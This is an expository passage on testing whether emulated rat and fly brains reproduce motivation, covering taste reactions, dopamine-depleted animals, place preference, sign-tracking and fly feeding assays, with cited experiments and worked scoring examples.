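Showing that taste reactions change with hunger would not show that the forebrain works. Grill and Norgren report in *Chronically decerebrate rats demonstrate satiation but not bait shyness* that hungry decerebrate rats, like intact rats, swallowed a taste they had rejected when full. But they lacked bait shyness, the tendency to reject a taste that has been followed by illness. Learned aversion is therefore a better test of the forebrain than inborn liking. Experimenters could teach a rat to dislike a particular flavour before scanning it,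 then check whether the emulation gapes at that flavour but not at plain sugar. This result would show that some of the forebrain works and still controls the face, but not that the parts that produce wanting work.

A failed test is more informative than a passed one, because forebrain damage can disturb reactions that the brainstem produces normally on its own. Grill and Norgren also removed the parts of the brain above and in front of the thalamus but left the thalamus connected. These rats rejected every taste, including sugar. Damage to the subthalamic nucleus, a small region that helps control movement, has a milder effect. In *The subthalamic nucleus keeps you high on emotion*, rats with this damage made fewer liking reactions to sugar at every concentration, but their aversive reactions stayed normal. A copy that gaped at sugar could therefore have a fault far from its brainstem or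 tongue.

The test is still a sensible early target for a rodent emulation because it might need only a model of the brainstem with working taste inputs. If the simulated face is too crude, the tester could read the motor neurons of the tongue and jaw directly.

### Rats and mice without dopamine

The best-known evidence that liking differs from wanting comes from rats that lost nearly all their dopamine but kept their reactions to sugar. Berridge and Robinson injected 28 rats with a toxin that kills dopamine neurons and gave ten others a harmless injection. They analysed only the 12 poisoned rats that refused all food throughout the 17 days of recovery and testing. They kept these rats alive by tube feeding.

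These 12 rats made as many liking reactions to sugar as the healthy rats did, and made more to a strong solution than to a weak one. Their aversive reactions to quinine were also normal. On average they had lost 90% of the dopamine in the neostriatum, a large region next to the nucleus accumbens, and 74% in the accumbens itself. Eight had lost more than 98% in the neostriatum, but only three had lost more than 99% in both regions. The claim about near-total loss in the accumbens is therefore based on very few animals, though their results agree with the others'.

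After an earlier version of the experiment, the researcher Jane Stewart suggested to Berridge and Robinson that the toxin might have cut the forebrain's control over the face, so that the rats reacted like decerebrate ones while their forebrains felt no pleasure. To test this, Berridge and Robinson gave eight of the depleted rats a new sweet taste followed by lithium chloride, and repeated the pairing until the rats had received it three times. The rats came to gape at the taste as much as healthy rats did. Decerebrate rats cannot learn this, so the forebrain must still have been influencing the reactions.

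They also gave depleted rats diazepam, a sedative that makes food taste better to rats, and liking reactions rose as they do in healthy animals. This is weaker evidence against Stewart's explanation, since drugs of this kind increase liking reactions even when injected into the hindbrain. The learning experiment is also limited, because it showed that the rats could learn to dislike a taste, but not that they could learn to like one.

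Genetics offers a cleaner way to remove dopamine. In *Reward without dopamine*, Cannon and Palmiter (2003) found that mice that could not make dopamine still preferred sweet solutions. The mice chose between bottles, so the result extends the earlier finding from reflex-like facial movements to voluntary drinking. But in *Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum restores instrumental conditioning*, Robinson, Rainwater and colleagues (2006) found that similar mice would not work for food. The mice learned to press the correct lever when the team restored their dopamine with the drug L-dopa. Caffeine made them move and eat more but did not give them a preference for that lever, so inactivity alone did not explain their failure to learn.

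*Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards* (2003) found that mice with 70% more dopamine than normal in their synapses showed more wanting for a sweet reward in a runway, but no more liking of its taste.

Two-bottle tests on animals with partial dopamine damage give less consistent results. *What can rodent models tell us about apathy and associated neuropsychiatric symptoms* reviewed such tests in models of Parkinson's disease and found no clear pattern, perhaps because laboratories used different fasting protocols and session lengths. Even so, the experiments on severe depletion suggest that an emulation with no working dopamine system could react normally to sugar and choose it over water. A modeller who relied on these tests could easily miss that the system wasn't working.

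### Drugs that change liking

Opioids do change liking if they reach one of the hedonic hotspots. Castro and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers injected DAMGO, a drug that activates one type of opioid receptor, into the shell of the nucleus accumbens in rats. Injections anywhere in the shell made the rats eat more. Injections in the hotspot, which is the upper front quarter of the shell, also tripled liking reactions, while injections elsewhere in the shell did not increase liking.

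The newest hotspot is in the olfactory tubercle, a region at the base of the forebrain that receives signals about smell. Murata and Berridge (2026), in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, injected DAMGO into the inner front part of the tubercle in 13 rats. Liking scores during one minute of sugar were about five points higher than after a dummy injection in the same rats. In 12 other rats, injections into the outer front part lowered the score by about two points and increased signs of disgust. The rats made no liking movements before the sugar arrived, so the drug was not simply triggering tongue movements by itself.

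An emulation could lack opioid signaling in its hedonic hotspots and still react normally to sugar. In *Endocannabinoid-Enhanced “Liking” in Nucleus Accumbens Shell Hedonic Hotspot Requires Endogenous Opioid Signals*, injecting anandamide, a cannabis-like chemical that the brain makes itself, into the accumbens hotspot raised liking reactions by 28% on average. Naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors, abolished the increase. Naloxone alone did not change liking reactions, so ordinary liking did not depend on opioid signals at that site. To find out whether an emulation's hotspots work, a tester would have to stimulate them and compare the change in liking reactions with the change in living rats, which would not be possible if the emulation lacked opioid receptors.

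### Sugar without sweetness

Taste is not the only reason animals prefer sugar. *Food reward in the absence of taste receptor signaling* (de Araujo, Oliveira-Maia and colleagues, 2008) studied mice without a working *trpm5* gene, which cells need to detect sweetness. The mice still came to prefer sucrose, based on its calories. The review *Dietary sugars* adds that drinking sucrose released dopamine in these mice's ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens. In later 24-hour tests, mice without the working gene learned to prefer glucose but not fructose, so this non-taste signal depends on which sugar reaches the gut.

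For an animal to prefer sugar it cannot taste, its brain has to receive a signal of the sugar's nutrient value. In *Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar*, two groups of sweet-blind mice learned to favour the side where they had drunk sucrose over the side where they had drunk a calorie-free sweetener. The two groups chose the sucrose side 70% and 79% of the time. Mice without one type of neuron in the hypothalamus chose it 50% of the time, which is chance. The Scientist's *Sensing Calories Without Taste* describes a similar preference in flies that could not taste sugar. They at first chose equally between sugar water and plain water, but favoured the sugar water after 15 hours without food.

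A faithful brain emulation without a gut could fail a long preference test. The original rat learns over several hours that the sugar bottle supplies energy as well as sweetness. The copy gets only the sweetness, so its preference may grow less than the rat's, even if every neuron matches. A choice between sucrose and saccharin should show this difference clearly. Mice in *Deletion of the sodium leak channel NALCN in dopamine neurons* clearly preferred sucrose, and calories probably contributed to that preference.

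A copy with a simulated gut but no sense of sweetness could produce the reverse error. Its sucrose preference would start at 50% but could climb to 70% or more as it learned which bottle had the calories. A tester who looked only at the final score might conclude that the copy's sense of taste was fine.

Results from long sessions depend less on learning where the bottles are and more on the gut. For a copy without a gut, the best compromise is probably a long test in which both the copy and the original animal drink saccharin, since neither gets calories from it. Taste reaction tests mostly avoid the problem because the rat receives only 1 ml and reacts within seconds.

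### Why wanting tests still need a measure of liking

A brainstem can pass the taste reactivity test and a mouse without dopamine can pass the two-bottle test, but both are still useful alongside tests of how hard the copy works. Lever presses and choices cannot show by themselves why an animal has stopped working. Berridge and Robinson point out that experimenters who rely on such measures treat wanting and liking as the same thing, because they infer how much an animal likes a reward from how much it wants it.

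Animals can eat more of a food without liking it more, so measuring only how much they eat can be misleading. Electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus makes rats eat avidly, and researchers once thought it did so by making food taste better. But when Berridge and Elliot Valenstein scored the rats' taste reactions during stimulation, the rats showed no more signs of liking and, if anything, more signs of disgust.

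The same reasoning applies to the copy that pressed 20 times for a pellet when its original pressed 60. One possible explanation was that signals from its tongue never reached its brain. If sugar in the mouth produces tongue movements and quinine produces gapes, the signals reach at least the brainstem, and the tester can look for the fault in wanting, memory or movement. If sugar produces no reaction, the taste input or the simulated face needs repair before the lever test can be interpreted. If the copy gapes at sugar, its early stop may be reasonable, since the original would not have pressed 60 times for a food that disgusted it.

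## Conditioned place preference and sign-tracking

Taste reactions show how an animal responds to sugar already in its mouth. Most of an animal's behavior around food happens earlier, when it comes across a place or signal it has learned to connect with eating. Two standard tests measure how strongly such places and signals attract the animal. In conditioned place preference, experimenters record how long an animal stays in a room where it once received a drug or food. In sign-tracking experiments, a signal appears before food arrives somewhere else, and experimenters record whether the animal goes to the signal or to the place where the food will drop. As with the earlier tests, predictions about a copy are inferences from living animals.

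### Learning to prefer a room

*Morphine reward in dopamine-deficient mice* (Hnasko, Sotak and Palmiter, 2005) used a typical version of the place-preference test. The box had two compartments, each 20 centimetres square, joined by a narrow grey passage. The compartments differed in wall colour, floor texture and smell (clove or ginger), so a mouse could easily tell them apart. On the first day each mouse explored the whole box for 25 minutes. On days three to five it received saline every morning before 25 minutes shut in one compartment, and morphine every afternoon before 25 minutes shut in the other. On day six it explored the whole box again, without morphine.

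The score is the share of its time that the mouse spends on the morphine side:

place score = time in morphine compartment / (time in morphine compartment + time in saline compartment)

Time in the passage does not count toward the score. A mouse that spends 10 minutes in each compartment and 5 in the passage on day one scores 50%. If it spends 13 minutes in the morphine compartment and 7 in the other on day six, it scores 65%, so its preference is the 15-point rise.

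Experimenters usually run the final test without the drug because drugs change how animals move. Morphine makes normal mice run about, and constant running between rooms could easily mask a preference. Without the drug, the mouse also has to act on what it remembers, since nothing in the box rewards it any more.

The choice of room for the drug matters too. In an unbiased design, the two rooms attract untrained animals about equally, and the experimenter balances which room goes with the drug. Hnasko and colleagues also dropped any mouse that spent more than 65% of its first day in one compartment. In a biased design, the experimenter finds out which room each animal likes less and gives the drug there. The score then has plenty of space to rise, but a rise is harder to interpret. A mouse that avoided the white room because its brightness frightened it may spend more time there later because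 it has got used to the walls, or because the drug calmed it.

With an emulation, the tester can control for an initial liking for one room as in the sucrose test, by starting runs from the same saved state with the reward in a different room each time. A further run with no reward would show any such liking.

### Morphine preference without dopamine

Hnasko and colleagues were mainly interested in mice that could not make dopamine. These mice hardly move or eat, and need daily injections of L-dopa to survive, which restores their dopamine for about eight hours. The team gave them morphine 18 to 24 hours after the last L-dopa injection, when their dopamine had fallen below 1% of normal. On the two days of free exploration, the mice got caffeine, which raised their activity to about 45% of normal, enough for them to explore the box.

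The dopamine-deficient mice came to prefer the morphine room about as much as normal mice did at 5 and 10 mg of morphine per kilogram, but showed no preference at 2.5 mg/kg. The team then repeated the low dose but replaced the caffeine with L-dopa, so that the mice had dopamine while they explored but still had none during training. This time they preferred the morphine room. They must have learned about the room without dopamine, and dopamine helped them act on what they had learned. The groups were small (8 to 13 mice), and L-dopa surely differs from caffeine in more than one way, so the experiment is better evidence of when dopamine matters than of exactly what it does.

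The same method would work on an emulation whose dopamine system the tester can switch off. Suppose a copy shows no preference after training. If a preference appears when the tester boosts dopamine only during the final exploration, the copy had learned which room was rewarding but was not seeking it out.

A normal score can also come from an abnormal mechanism. Hnasko, Sotak and Palmiter, in *Cocaine-Conditioned Place Preference by Dopamine-Deficient Mice Is Mediated by Serotonin*, found that mice without dopamine also preferred a room where they had received cocaine, though only at intermediate doses. A drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor abolished this preference in normal mice but not in the dopamine-deficient mice. Fluoxetine, which acts on serotonin, produced a place preference in the dopamine-deficient mice but not in normal ones, and a serotonin blocker abolished the dopamine-deficient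 mice's preference for the cocaine room. At the right dose, the two groups therefore got similar scores through different mechanisms. An emulation might also get a normal score through a different mechanism, and a tester could detect this only by blocking one of the mechanisms, which requires an emulation with the right receptors.

The results in monkeys are less clear. Yan, Rizak and colleagues (2015), in *Severe dopaminergic neuron loss in rhesus monkey brain*, found that monkeys with mild Parkinsonian symptoms formed and kept a preference for morphine as well as healthy monkeys did, but maintained it less well once the symptoms were severe. The difference between species could explain why these results differ from those in mice. Another possible explanation is that the monkeys had lost the dopamine neurons themselves, whereas the mice lacked only the dopamine. In the cocaine experiments,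 quinpirole, a drug that quiets dopamine neurons, abolished the preference even in mice without dopamine, and Hnasko and colleagues suspect that the neurons release some other transmitter that matters. If so, an emulation with silent dopamine neurons would behave differently from one whose dopamine neurons fire normally but have no dopamine to release.

### What else changes the place score

The place preference score depends on memory, since an animal that has forgotten which room held the reward will look as if it does not care about the reward. An emulation without plasticity could show only a preference that the original animal learned before the scan.

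An animal can come to prefer the place where it received a drug because the drug relieved something unpleasant. *The mGluR5 Antagonist Fenobam Induces Analgesic Conditioned Place Preference in Mice* reports that fenobam, a painkiller, produced a preference in mice with an injured nerve but not in mice that had undergone sham surgery. Morphine produced a preference in both groups. A drug that relieves anxiety could raise the score in the same way if the box frightens the animal. An emulation that felt no pain or fear would get no such relief, so it could score lower than the original animal even if it found the drug just as pleasant.

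Novelty can bias the test in a similar direction. Rodents tend to explore unfamiliar places, and a drugged animal may take in less of its surroundings during training. The drug room is then still partly new on the test day and attracts the animal for that reason alone. Recall can also depend on whether the animal is in the same state as when it learned. A rat that learned about a room under morphine may recall it poorly without morphine, and a rat that learned while hungry may recall it poorly when full. The tester should at least keep the copy and the original equally hungry at each stage.

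Movement affects the score less than it affects a breakpoint, because a slow animal can still choose where to sit. But a copy that walks into the nearest compartment and stops will score 0% or 100% by chance, so the tester should count crossings as well as minutes. *Mu opioid receptors on vGluT2-expressing glutamatergic neurons modulate opioid reward* shows why a separate movement check is useful. Mice that lacked opioid receptors on one class of excitatory neuron spent less time in the room where they had received oxycodone, while normal mice spent more. Both groups moved about equally after a saline injection, so slow movement does not explain the missing preference.

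The copy may also be unable to tell the rooms apart, for example because its simulated nose does not distinguish clove from ginger and its paws do not feel the floor. Pairing one room with something unpleasant is a reasonable check. If the copy learns to avoid that room, it can sense the difference, remember it and walk away.

Even with all these controls, the place score combines how much the animal liked the reward, how well it learned where the reward was and how keenly it sought it later. The odour and place tests used on flies also combine these three processes. If an emulation's score matches the animal's, that suggests all three work, but a mismatch does not show which one failed.

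### A lever that does nothing

Sign-tracking experiments separate learning from wanting more clearly than conditioned place preference does. *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience* (Meyer, Lovic and colleagues, 2012) pooled six years of data from 1,878 male rats that had gone through nearly identical training. A lit lever slides into the chamber next to a food cup, stays for eight seconds and slides out. A banana-flavoured pellet then drops into the cup, whatever the rat has done. Each rat gets 25 of these pairings in a daily session, about 90 seconds apart, for five days.

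Pressing the lever has no effect, so the quickest way to get the pellet is to wait at the cup. Some rats, called goal-trackers, go to the cup as soon as the lever appears. Others, called sign-trackers, hurry to the lever, sniff and gnaw it, and go to the cup only when the lever has gone. The psychologist Zener described similar behaviour in dogs in 1937. When a bell signalled food, some dogs moved towards the bell, some stared at the food pan, and others looked back and forth between the two.

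Meyer and colleagues combine three measurements, all taken while the lever is out, into the Pavlovian conditioned approach index:

response bias = (lever presses − cup entries) / (lever presses + cup entries)

probability difference = share of trials with a lever press − share of trials with a cup entry

latency score = (average seconds to reach the cup − average seconds to reach the lever) / 8

index = (response bias + probability difference + latency score) / 3

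Suppose a rat makes 30 lever contacts and 10 cup entries in a session. Its response bias is (30 − 10)/(30 + 10), or 0.5. If it contacts the lever on 80% of trials and enters the cup on 40%, its probability difference is 0.4. The lever stays out for 8 seconds, so if the rat takes 2 seconds on average to reach the lever and 5 to reach the cup, its latency score is (5 − 2)/8, or 0.375. The mean of the three scores is 0.425, on a scale from −1 (pure goal-tracking) to +1 (pure sign-tracking).

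Each rat's final index is the average of its scores on days four and five. Meyer and colleagues call a rat a sign-tracker at 0.5 or above and a goal-tracker at −0.5 or below, so the rat in the example counts as intermediate even though it touched the lever three times as often as it entered the cup. They chose these cut-offs after examining the behaviour of 370 rats trial by trial. Rats beyond either cut-off made only one of the two responses on most trials, while those in between usually made both. *Beyond dopamine*, a 2026 review, describes the index and these cut-offs as still widely used, though Meyer and colleagues themselves call the cut-offs somewhat arbitrary. The index is better than the label for comparing a copy with its original, because scores of 0.48 and 0.52 are nearly the same but get different labels.

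By these criteria, 657 of the rats (35%) were sign-trackers, 571 (30%) were goal-trackers and 650 (35%) were intermediate. Sign-trackers and goal-trackers learned at about the same rate. Another 51 rats, which got levers and pellets at unrelated times, learned neither response. By the end of training, goal-trackers entered the cup far more often when the lever was out than between trials, so they were not simply staying near the cup.

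### How much the index says about a rat

If sign-trackers want the lever, they should work to get it. Some of the rats later went into a chamber with no food, where poking their nose into one of two holes made the lever appear for a few seconds. The index correlated with this poking at 0.62 in one study and 0.64 in another, so it explained about 40% of the variation between rats. *Incentive salience attribution, "sensation-seeking" and "novelty-seeking" are independent traits* reports that it explained only about 15% in a large sample of another stock. This newer study used a measure that adds contacts with the lever to the nose pokes, because sign-trackers are so drawn to the lever that they stop poking. The two figures are therefore not quite comparable, but the lower one is a reason not to treat the index as a summary of everything a rat feels about cues.

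The same doubt applies to drug cues. Meyer and colleagues cite experiments in which sign-trackers responded more strongly than goal-trackers to cues for cocaine. But *Sensitivity to food and cocaine cues are independent traits* tested 2,716 rats at two universities and found that the two sensitivities were independent. A copy that matched its original on a food lever could therefore still differ from it in its response to drug cues.

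Whether a rat tends to sign-track or goal-track also varies with its supplier and colony. *Variation in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Behavior* (Fitzpatrick, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2013) compared 442 Sprague-Dawley rats from Harlan with 115 from Charles River. The Harlan rats tended towards sign-tracking and the Charles River rats towards goal-tracking. Colonies from the same supplier also differed, including two Charles River colonies in the same Michigan town. A later and much larger study, *Genetic characterization of outbred Sprague Dawley rats*, found that the two suppliers' rats had diverged greatly in their genetics, and that even rats from different rooms of one facility could differ. It also found 46 associations between genetic variants and measures of the approach behaviour.

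Early life may also account for some of the variation. Rats separated from their mothers sign-tracked more as adults, and rats from enriched cages sign-tracked less than rats raised alone. Living rats used for comparison should therefore come from the original's colony, and preferably from its litter. Compared with the average for Sprague-Dawley rats, a perfect copy of a Charles River goal-tracker might wrongly appear to have lost interest in levers.

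### Dopamine in sign-trackers and goal-trackers

According to one theory, dopamine carries a prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. At first the pellet is unexpected, so it causes a burst of dopamine. As the animal learns that the lever predicts the pellet, the burst should move from the pellet to the lever. Sign-trackers and goal-trackers both learn the prediction, so both should show the shift.

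Flagel, Clark and colleagues (2011), in *A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning*, measured dopamine ten times a second in the nucleus accumbens of rats from two selectively bred lines. One line reliably sign-tracks and the other reliably goal-tracks. In the sign-trackers, the dopamine response to the lever grew over six sessions and the response to the pellet shrank, as the theory predicts. In the goal-trackers, the pellet kept causing a burst of dopamine throughout, and the relative size of the responses to lever and pellet did not change. Each line had only five rats, but the team found the same two patterns in 11 rats that were not selectively bred.

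The team then gave other rats the dopamine blocker flupenthixol before each of the first seven sessions. The drug suppressed both responses, so those sessions could not show whether the rats were learning. In the eighth session, the rats got saline instead. The 16 goal-trackers went to the cup about as readily as goal-trackers that had never had the drug, so they had learned while on it. The 22 sign-trackers did not go to the lever, and they had not become goal-trackers either.

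The results from the drugged rats suggest that a copied sign-tracker without working dopamine, if it had to learn the task from scratch, would be more likely to do very little when the lever appeared than to become a goal-tracker. A copied goal-tracker might learn normally even with a badly damaged dopamine system. A laboratory that wants to know whether its emulation has a working dopamine system should therefore scan an animal that is clearly a sign-tracker.

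A wiring map may not be enough to determine whether an emulated rat will be a sign-tracker or a goal-tracker. *Dopamine receptor sensitivity and Pavlovian conditioned approach* found that rats with more sensitive D2 receptors, one of the main types of dopamine receptor, were more likely to sign-track. Wiring maps mostly miss such differences, so the two kinds of rat could have much the same map.

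Flagel and colleagues concluded that dopamine makes cues attractive and is not a universal teaching signal. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, a 2026 review, reaches the same conclusion and adds that switching off dopamine neurons with light during the cue disrupts the learning of sign-tracking but not of goal-tracking. The drug results are strong evidence for this view, but the recordings are less decisive because a prediction-error model can produce both patterns.

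### A model with two ways of learning

Lesaint, Sigaud and colleagues (2014) built that model in *Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses*. It combines two learning systems. One is a planner that learns which events follow which and works out the shortest route to the food. Since the food always lands in the cup, the planner favours going there. The other system learns a separate value for each object and adjusts it by a prediction error whenever the simulated rat attends to that object.

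For the object learner, the lever has an advantage over the cup. The lever is only ever present just before food, so its value climbs and stays high. The cup stays in the chamber between trials, and each time the rat checks it and finds it empty, its value drops. The model adds the two systems together:

pull of an action = (1 − w) × planner's value + w × object's value

Here w is a number between 0 and 1 that differs from rat to rat. Suppose, for illustration, that the object learner assigns 0.9 to the lever and 0.6 to the cup, while the planner assigns 0 to going straight to the cup and −0.2 to the detour by the lever. The lever's combined value is then 0.9w − 0.2(1 − w) and the cup's is 0.6w, so the lever has the higher value if w is above 0.4. The model chooses partly at random, so a rat with a w near 0.4 would switch between the two, as intermediate rats do.

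Lesaint and colleagues treat the object learner's prediction error as the dopamine signal. In a simulated sign-tracker, this signal moves from the pellet to the lever. A simulated goal-tracker attends to the cup, which loses value between trials. Every pellet is therefore better than expected, and the dopamine burst at the pellet persists. When a simulated drug blocks the prediction errors, the object learner stops learning but the planner keeps learning, as in the flupenthixol experiment.

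The model predicts that shorter gaps between trials produce more goal-tracking, because the rat has less time to find the cup empty. Earlier experiments had found less sign-tracking with shorter gaps. A tester running an emulation may be tempted to save computing time by skipping the 90 seconds between trials in which nothing happens. The emulation might then goal-track more than the original animal only because the gaps were shorter.

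Lesaint and colleagues also tried three other pairs of learning systems that reproduced the basic split between sign-trackers and goal-trackers. None reproduced the effect of the drug, and two also failed to reproduce the dopamine recordings. A copy's approach index can therefore match the original's even if the copy learns differently, so checking with a dopamine blocker is worthwhile.

The model has three faults. It does not represent how long anything takes. When the drug acts only in the nucleus accumbens, the simulated rats go to the cup instead of the lever, but real rats did not go to the cup any more than before. And the model changes its values only through new experience, whereas real rats with the drug in the accumbens lost interest in the lever on the first trial, so something in the rat can change how strongly a cue attracts it without relearning.

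### The salt experiment

*Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) provides the clearest demonstration of such a change. (This is Mike Robinson, not Terry Robinson, who developed the theory of wanting with Berridge.) Twelve rats were trained with three levers. One lever signalled a squirt of sugar solution into the mouth through an implanted tube. Another signalled a squirt of water about three times as salty as the sea, which made the rats gape in disgust. The third signalled nothing. The rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

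After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that induced a state of salt deficiency. Laboratory rats eat plenty of salt, so none of these had ever been in that state. The next day the levers appeared again, but no solutions were delivered. The first time the salt lever came out, the rats went straight to it and sniffed, gripped and gnawed it, even though the salt had tasted disgusting every time they had been given it. They pressed the lever more than ten times as much as on any earlier day.

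The change was specific to the salt lever. The rats approached the sugar lever about as much as before and still ignored the third lever, so the injections had not simply made them chew whatever was in reach. When the experimenters later gave them the salty water itself, the rats licked as if it were pleasant. A few days after that, with their salt levels back to normal, the rats were much less attracted to the salt lever. Their most recent taste of the strong salt had been pleasant, so a record of past pleasure cannot explain this drop in attraction.

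An animal that only looked up the stored value of the lever would have kept away from it. The rats must have remembered what the lever announced, namely saltiness, and worked out its appeal afresh from their current need. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* gives a formula for this, which in a simplified form is:

pull of the cue = learned value + log κ

The number κ (kappa) represents the state of the body and brain, and its natural logarithm is added to the learned value to give the pull. In the state the rat was trained in, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the pull equals the learned value. If the salt lever has a learned value of −1 and salt need raises κ to 10, the pull becomes about +1.3, and the rat approaches. The formula describes this reversal but does not explain how the brain sets κ, so a modeller who entered a κ of 10 by hand would be faking the result.

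This is about as demanding as a behavioural test of a copy can be, because a program trained on recordings of the rat would have no recording of salt need to imitate. A faithful emulation should pass if the original rat had learned about the levers before the scan and the tester can produce the need for salt. In a living rat, hormones signal the lack of salt to particular groups of neurons. Current models leave hormones out, so the tester would have to activate those neurons directly without changing anything else, including the learned values of the levers.

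Untested rats from the same colony would be a fair standard for the emulation, since essentially all 12 rats in the original experiment reacted the same way. The scanned rat cannot provide the score itself, because testing it before the scan would use up the novelty, and the scan destroys the rat. The task also has to stay close to the original one. In earlier experiments, rats that had to choose an action to obtain salt did not infer its new value until they had tasted it again.

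Passing the salt test would be only limited evidence about a copy's dopamine system. Robinson and Berridge found strong signs of activity in the nucleus accumbens and in the midbrain region that contains dopamine neurons when other rats met the salt lever while sodium-depleted. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens had no effect on salt appetite. That result doesn't establish whether a salt cue would still attract rats after the same treatment, so a copy that passes should still take the ordinary sign-tracking test.

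### Motivational style and the ways a lever can mislead

Sign-tracking separates motivation from ability better than the tests of work and choice do. In those tests, a copy that stops pressing early or avoids a barrier may have been unable to do more. Sign-trackers and goal-trackers have both learned that the lever means food. Both can walk to the lever or the food cup, which are a few centimetres apart, and both get the pellet wherever they go. They differ in which of the two places they are drawn to when the lever appears. If a copy of a sign-tracker runs to the cup as soon as the lever appears, it can move, has noticed the lever and has learned or remembered what it predicts, so its motivational style has probably changed.

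Goal-trackers are motivated too, so "style" describes their difference from sign-trackers better than "strength" does. They nibble and sniff the food cup much as sign-trackers nibble the lever. They can also be drawn to a lever under the right conditions. In the salt experiment, rats that had goal-tracked in an earlier test approached the salt lever as eagerly as the sign-trackers did, though there was no food cup to approach instead.

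Sign-tracking is also hard to explain as a good strategy. Meyer and colleagues describe pigeons that pecked a light at one end of a long box while food was briefly available at the other end, and kept pecking even when this made them miss the food. A copy that wasted time on a lever as its original did would be convincing for the same reason as one that reset the progressive-ratio lever too late.

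The table lists conclusions a tester might draw about the copy of a sign-tracker. The explanations are inferences from the experiments on living rats.

| What the copy does when the lever appears | Likely explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the lever | It has kept the original's style | Block dopamine and see whether the approach fades |
| Goes to the cup | The lever has lost its pull, or the copy hears the lever but cannot see where it is | Make the lever easier to see |
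| Does neither, but eats the pellets | It has not learned the signal, or its dopamine system does not work | Restore dopamine and train it again |
| Visits the cup as often as it does between trials | It has not learned what the lever predicts | Test its learning on a simpler task |

Visibility is the most serious complication, because rats approach only some kinds of signal. In *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes in the acquisition of Pavlovian sign-tracking*, Roughley and Killcross (2019) trained some rats with a lever and others with a click, because a lever draws rats to itself and a click sends them to the food. Meyer and colleagues likewise report that all rats become goal-trackers when the signal is a tone. A real lever can be both seen and heard, since it makes a noise as it slides out. A copy with good simulated hearing but poor simulated sight would in effect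 be getting a click, and it would go to the food cup as a normal rat would. The tester would then classify the copy as a goal-tracker when its only fault was poor sight.

The copy should therefore first show that it can find the lever by sight. The tester could slide the lever out silently on the left or right at random and reward the copy for going to that side. The tester should do this in a separate run from the same saved state, because a copy that had earned food from a lever would no longer be a fair subject for the main test.

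A slow body can distort the index too. Suppose the earlier rat, with an index of 0.43, always visited the lever at about 2 seconds and, on some trials, the cup at about 5. A copy with the same inclinations but half the speed would reach the lever at 4 seconds and the cup at 10, two seconds after the lever had gone. None of its cup visits would count, so its response bias would rise to 1 and its probability difference to 0.8. If the tester entered the full 8 seconds for the missing cup visits, its latency score would be 0.5 and its index 0.77. The copy of an intermediate rat would then look like a clear sign-tracker only because it moved slowly. If the rat had preferred to check the cup first, the same slowness would have made the copy look like a goal-tracker. The tester could detect the error by recording where the copy heads after the lever withdraws and how fast it walks when no reward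 is available.

The lever's position matters for similar reasons. Experimenters put it to the left of the cup for some rats and to the right for others. A copy that tends to veer left will find a lever on the left more easily and seem more of a sign-tracker there, so the tester should run both arrangements. The lever's height and stiffness also matter. Flagel and colleagues used a lever that moved at a force of 10 grams, so it registered most touches, but a simulated paw might brush against it too lightly to count. In a simulation, the tester can record every contact directly, whether or not the lever moves, provided that the living rats' contacts are scored from video in the same way.

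## How hunger, effort and reward are measured in flies

Researchers measure motivation in fruit flies by recording whether a fly extends its proboscis, how long it stays at a drop of food, and how much discomfort it accepts to reach food. These behaviors are simpler than those recorded in rats, because a fly can't press a rat's lever or gape at quinine. The evidence comes from living flies, so any conclusion about a brain emulation is an inference.

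### Proboscis extension and feeding counters

A hungry fly extends its proboscis to drink when sugar touches the taste hairs on its legs or mouthparts. An experimenter glues the fly on its back to a microscope slide, touches the hairs with sugar solution and notes whether the proboscis comes out. Hungrier flies respond more often, so many laboratories treat the response as a measure of motivation to feed.

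Mounting a fly on a slide makes it respond to sugar as if it were hungrier. Gordon and Masek (2021), in *Excessive energy expenditure due to acute physical restraint disrupts Drosophila motivational feeding*, found that the response to fructose rose by about 15 percentage points for every hour a fly spent on the slide, and by about 2 points for every hour without food. They equated one hour of mounting with roughly ten hours of fasting, though those rates suggest closer to eight. Anaesthesia and the type of glue made no difference. The likely cause is that mounted flies use up stored energy by constantly pushing against the slide to get free. A simulated fly that burns no energy might therefore seem less hungry than mounted living flies that had fasted for the same time.

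Electronic feeding counters record feeding while the fly walks freely. In the fly liquid-food interaction counter, or FLIC, the fly stands on a metal plate and completes an electrical circuit when it touches the liquid food. The legs produce a weaker signal than the proboscis, so the device can log tasting and drinking separately, for days if necessary. It measures how long the fly touches the food, not how much it swallows.

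Weaver and colleagues used the FLIC to show that the length and number of a fly's visits measure different things. Fed flies could choose between sugar solution and yeast with a little sugar. When the solution contained 20% sucrose instead of 2%, the flies stayed longer at each visit but did not visit more often. Arabinose, which is sweet but not nutritious for flies, also lengthened the visits. Sorbitol, which is nutritious but not sweet, did not. Starvation increased the number of visits to the yeast. Visit length in flies is therefore a little like lick-cluster size in rats, since both increase with sweetness.

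The counter's current distorts these visits. Mishra, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *The fly liquid-food electroshock assay (FLEA) suggests opposite roles for neuropeptide F*, filmed flies feeding in a dish, where the first drink typically lasted 12 seconds. In the FLIC, a typical proboscis contact lasted 3.2 seconds, even though the sugar was about six times as concentrated. Some of the gap arose because the device counts a drink with short pauses as several contacts. Joining contacts less than five seconds apart raised the typical length to 6.8 seconds. The current probably explains much of the rest. When the team measured intake with dyed food, flies swallowed only about a third as much with the current on as with it off. Visit lengths from a FLIC are therefore a poor target for a simulated fly that feels no current.

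### What hunger does to taste

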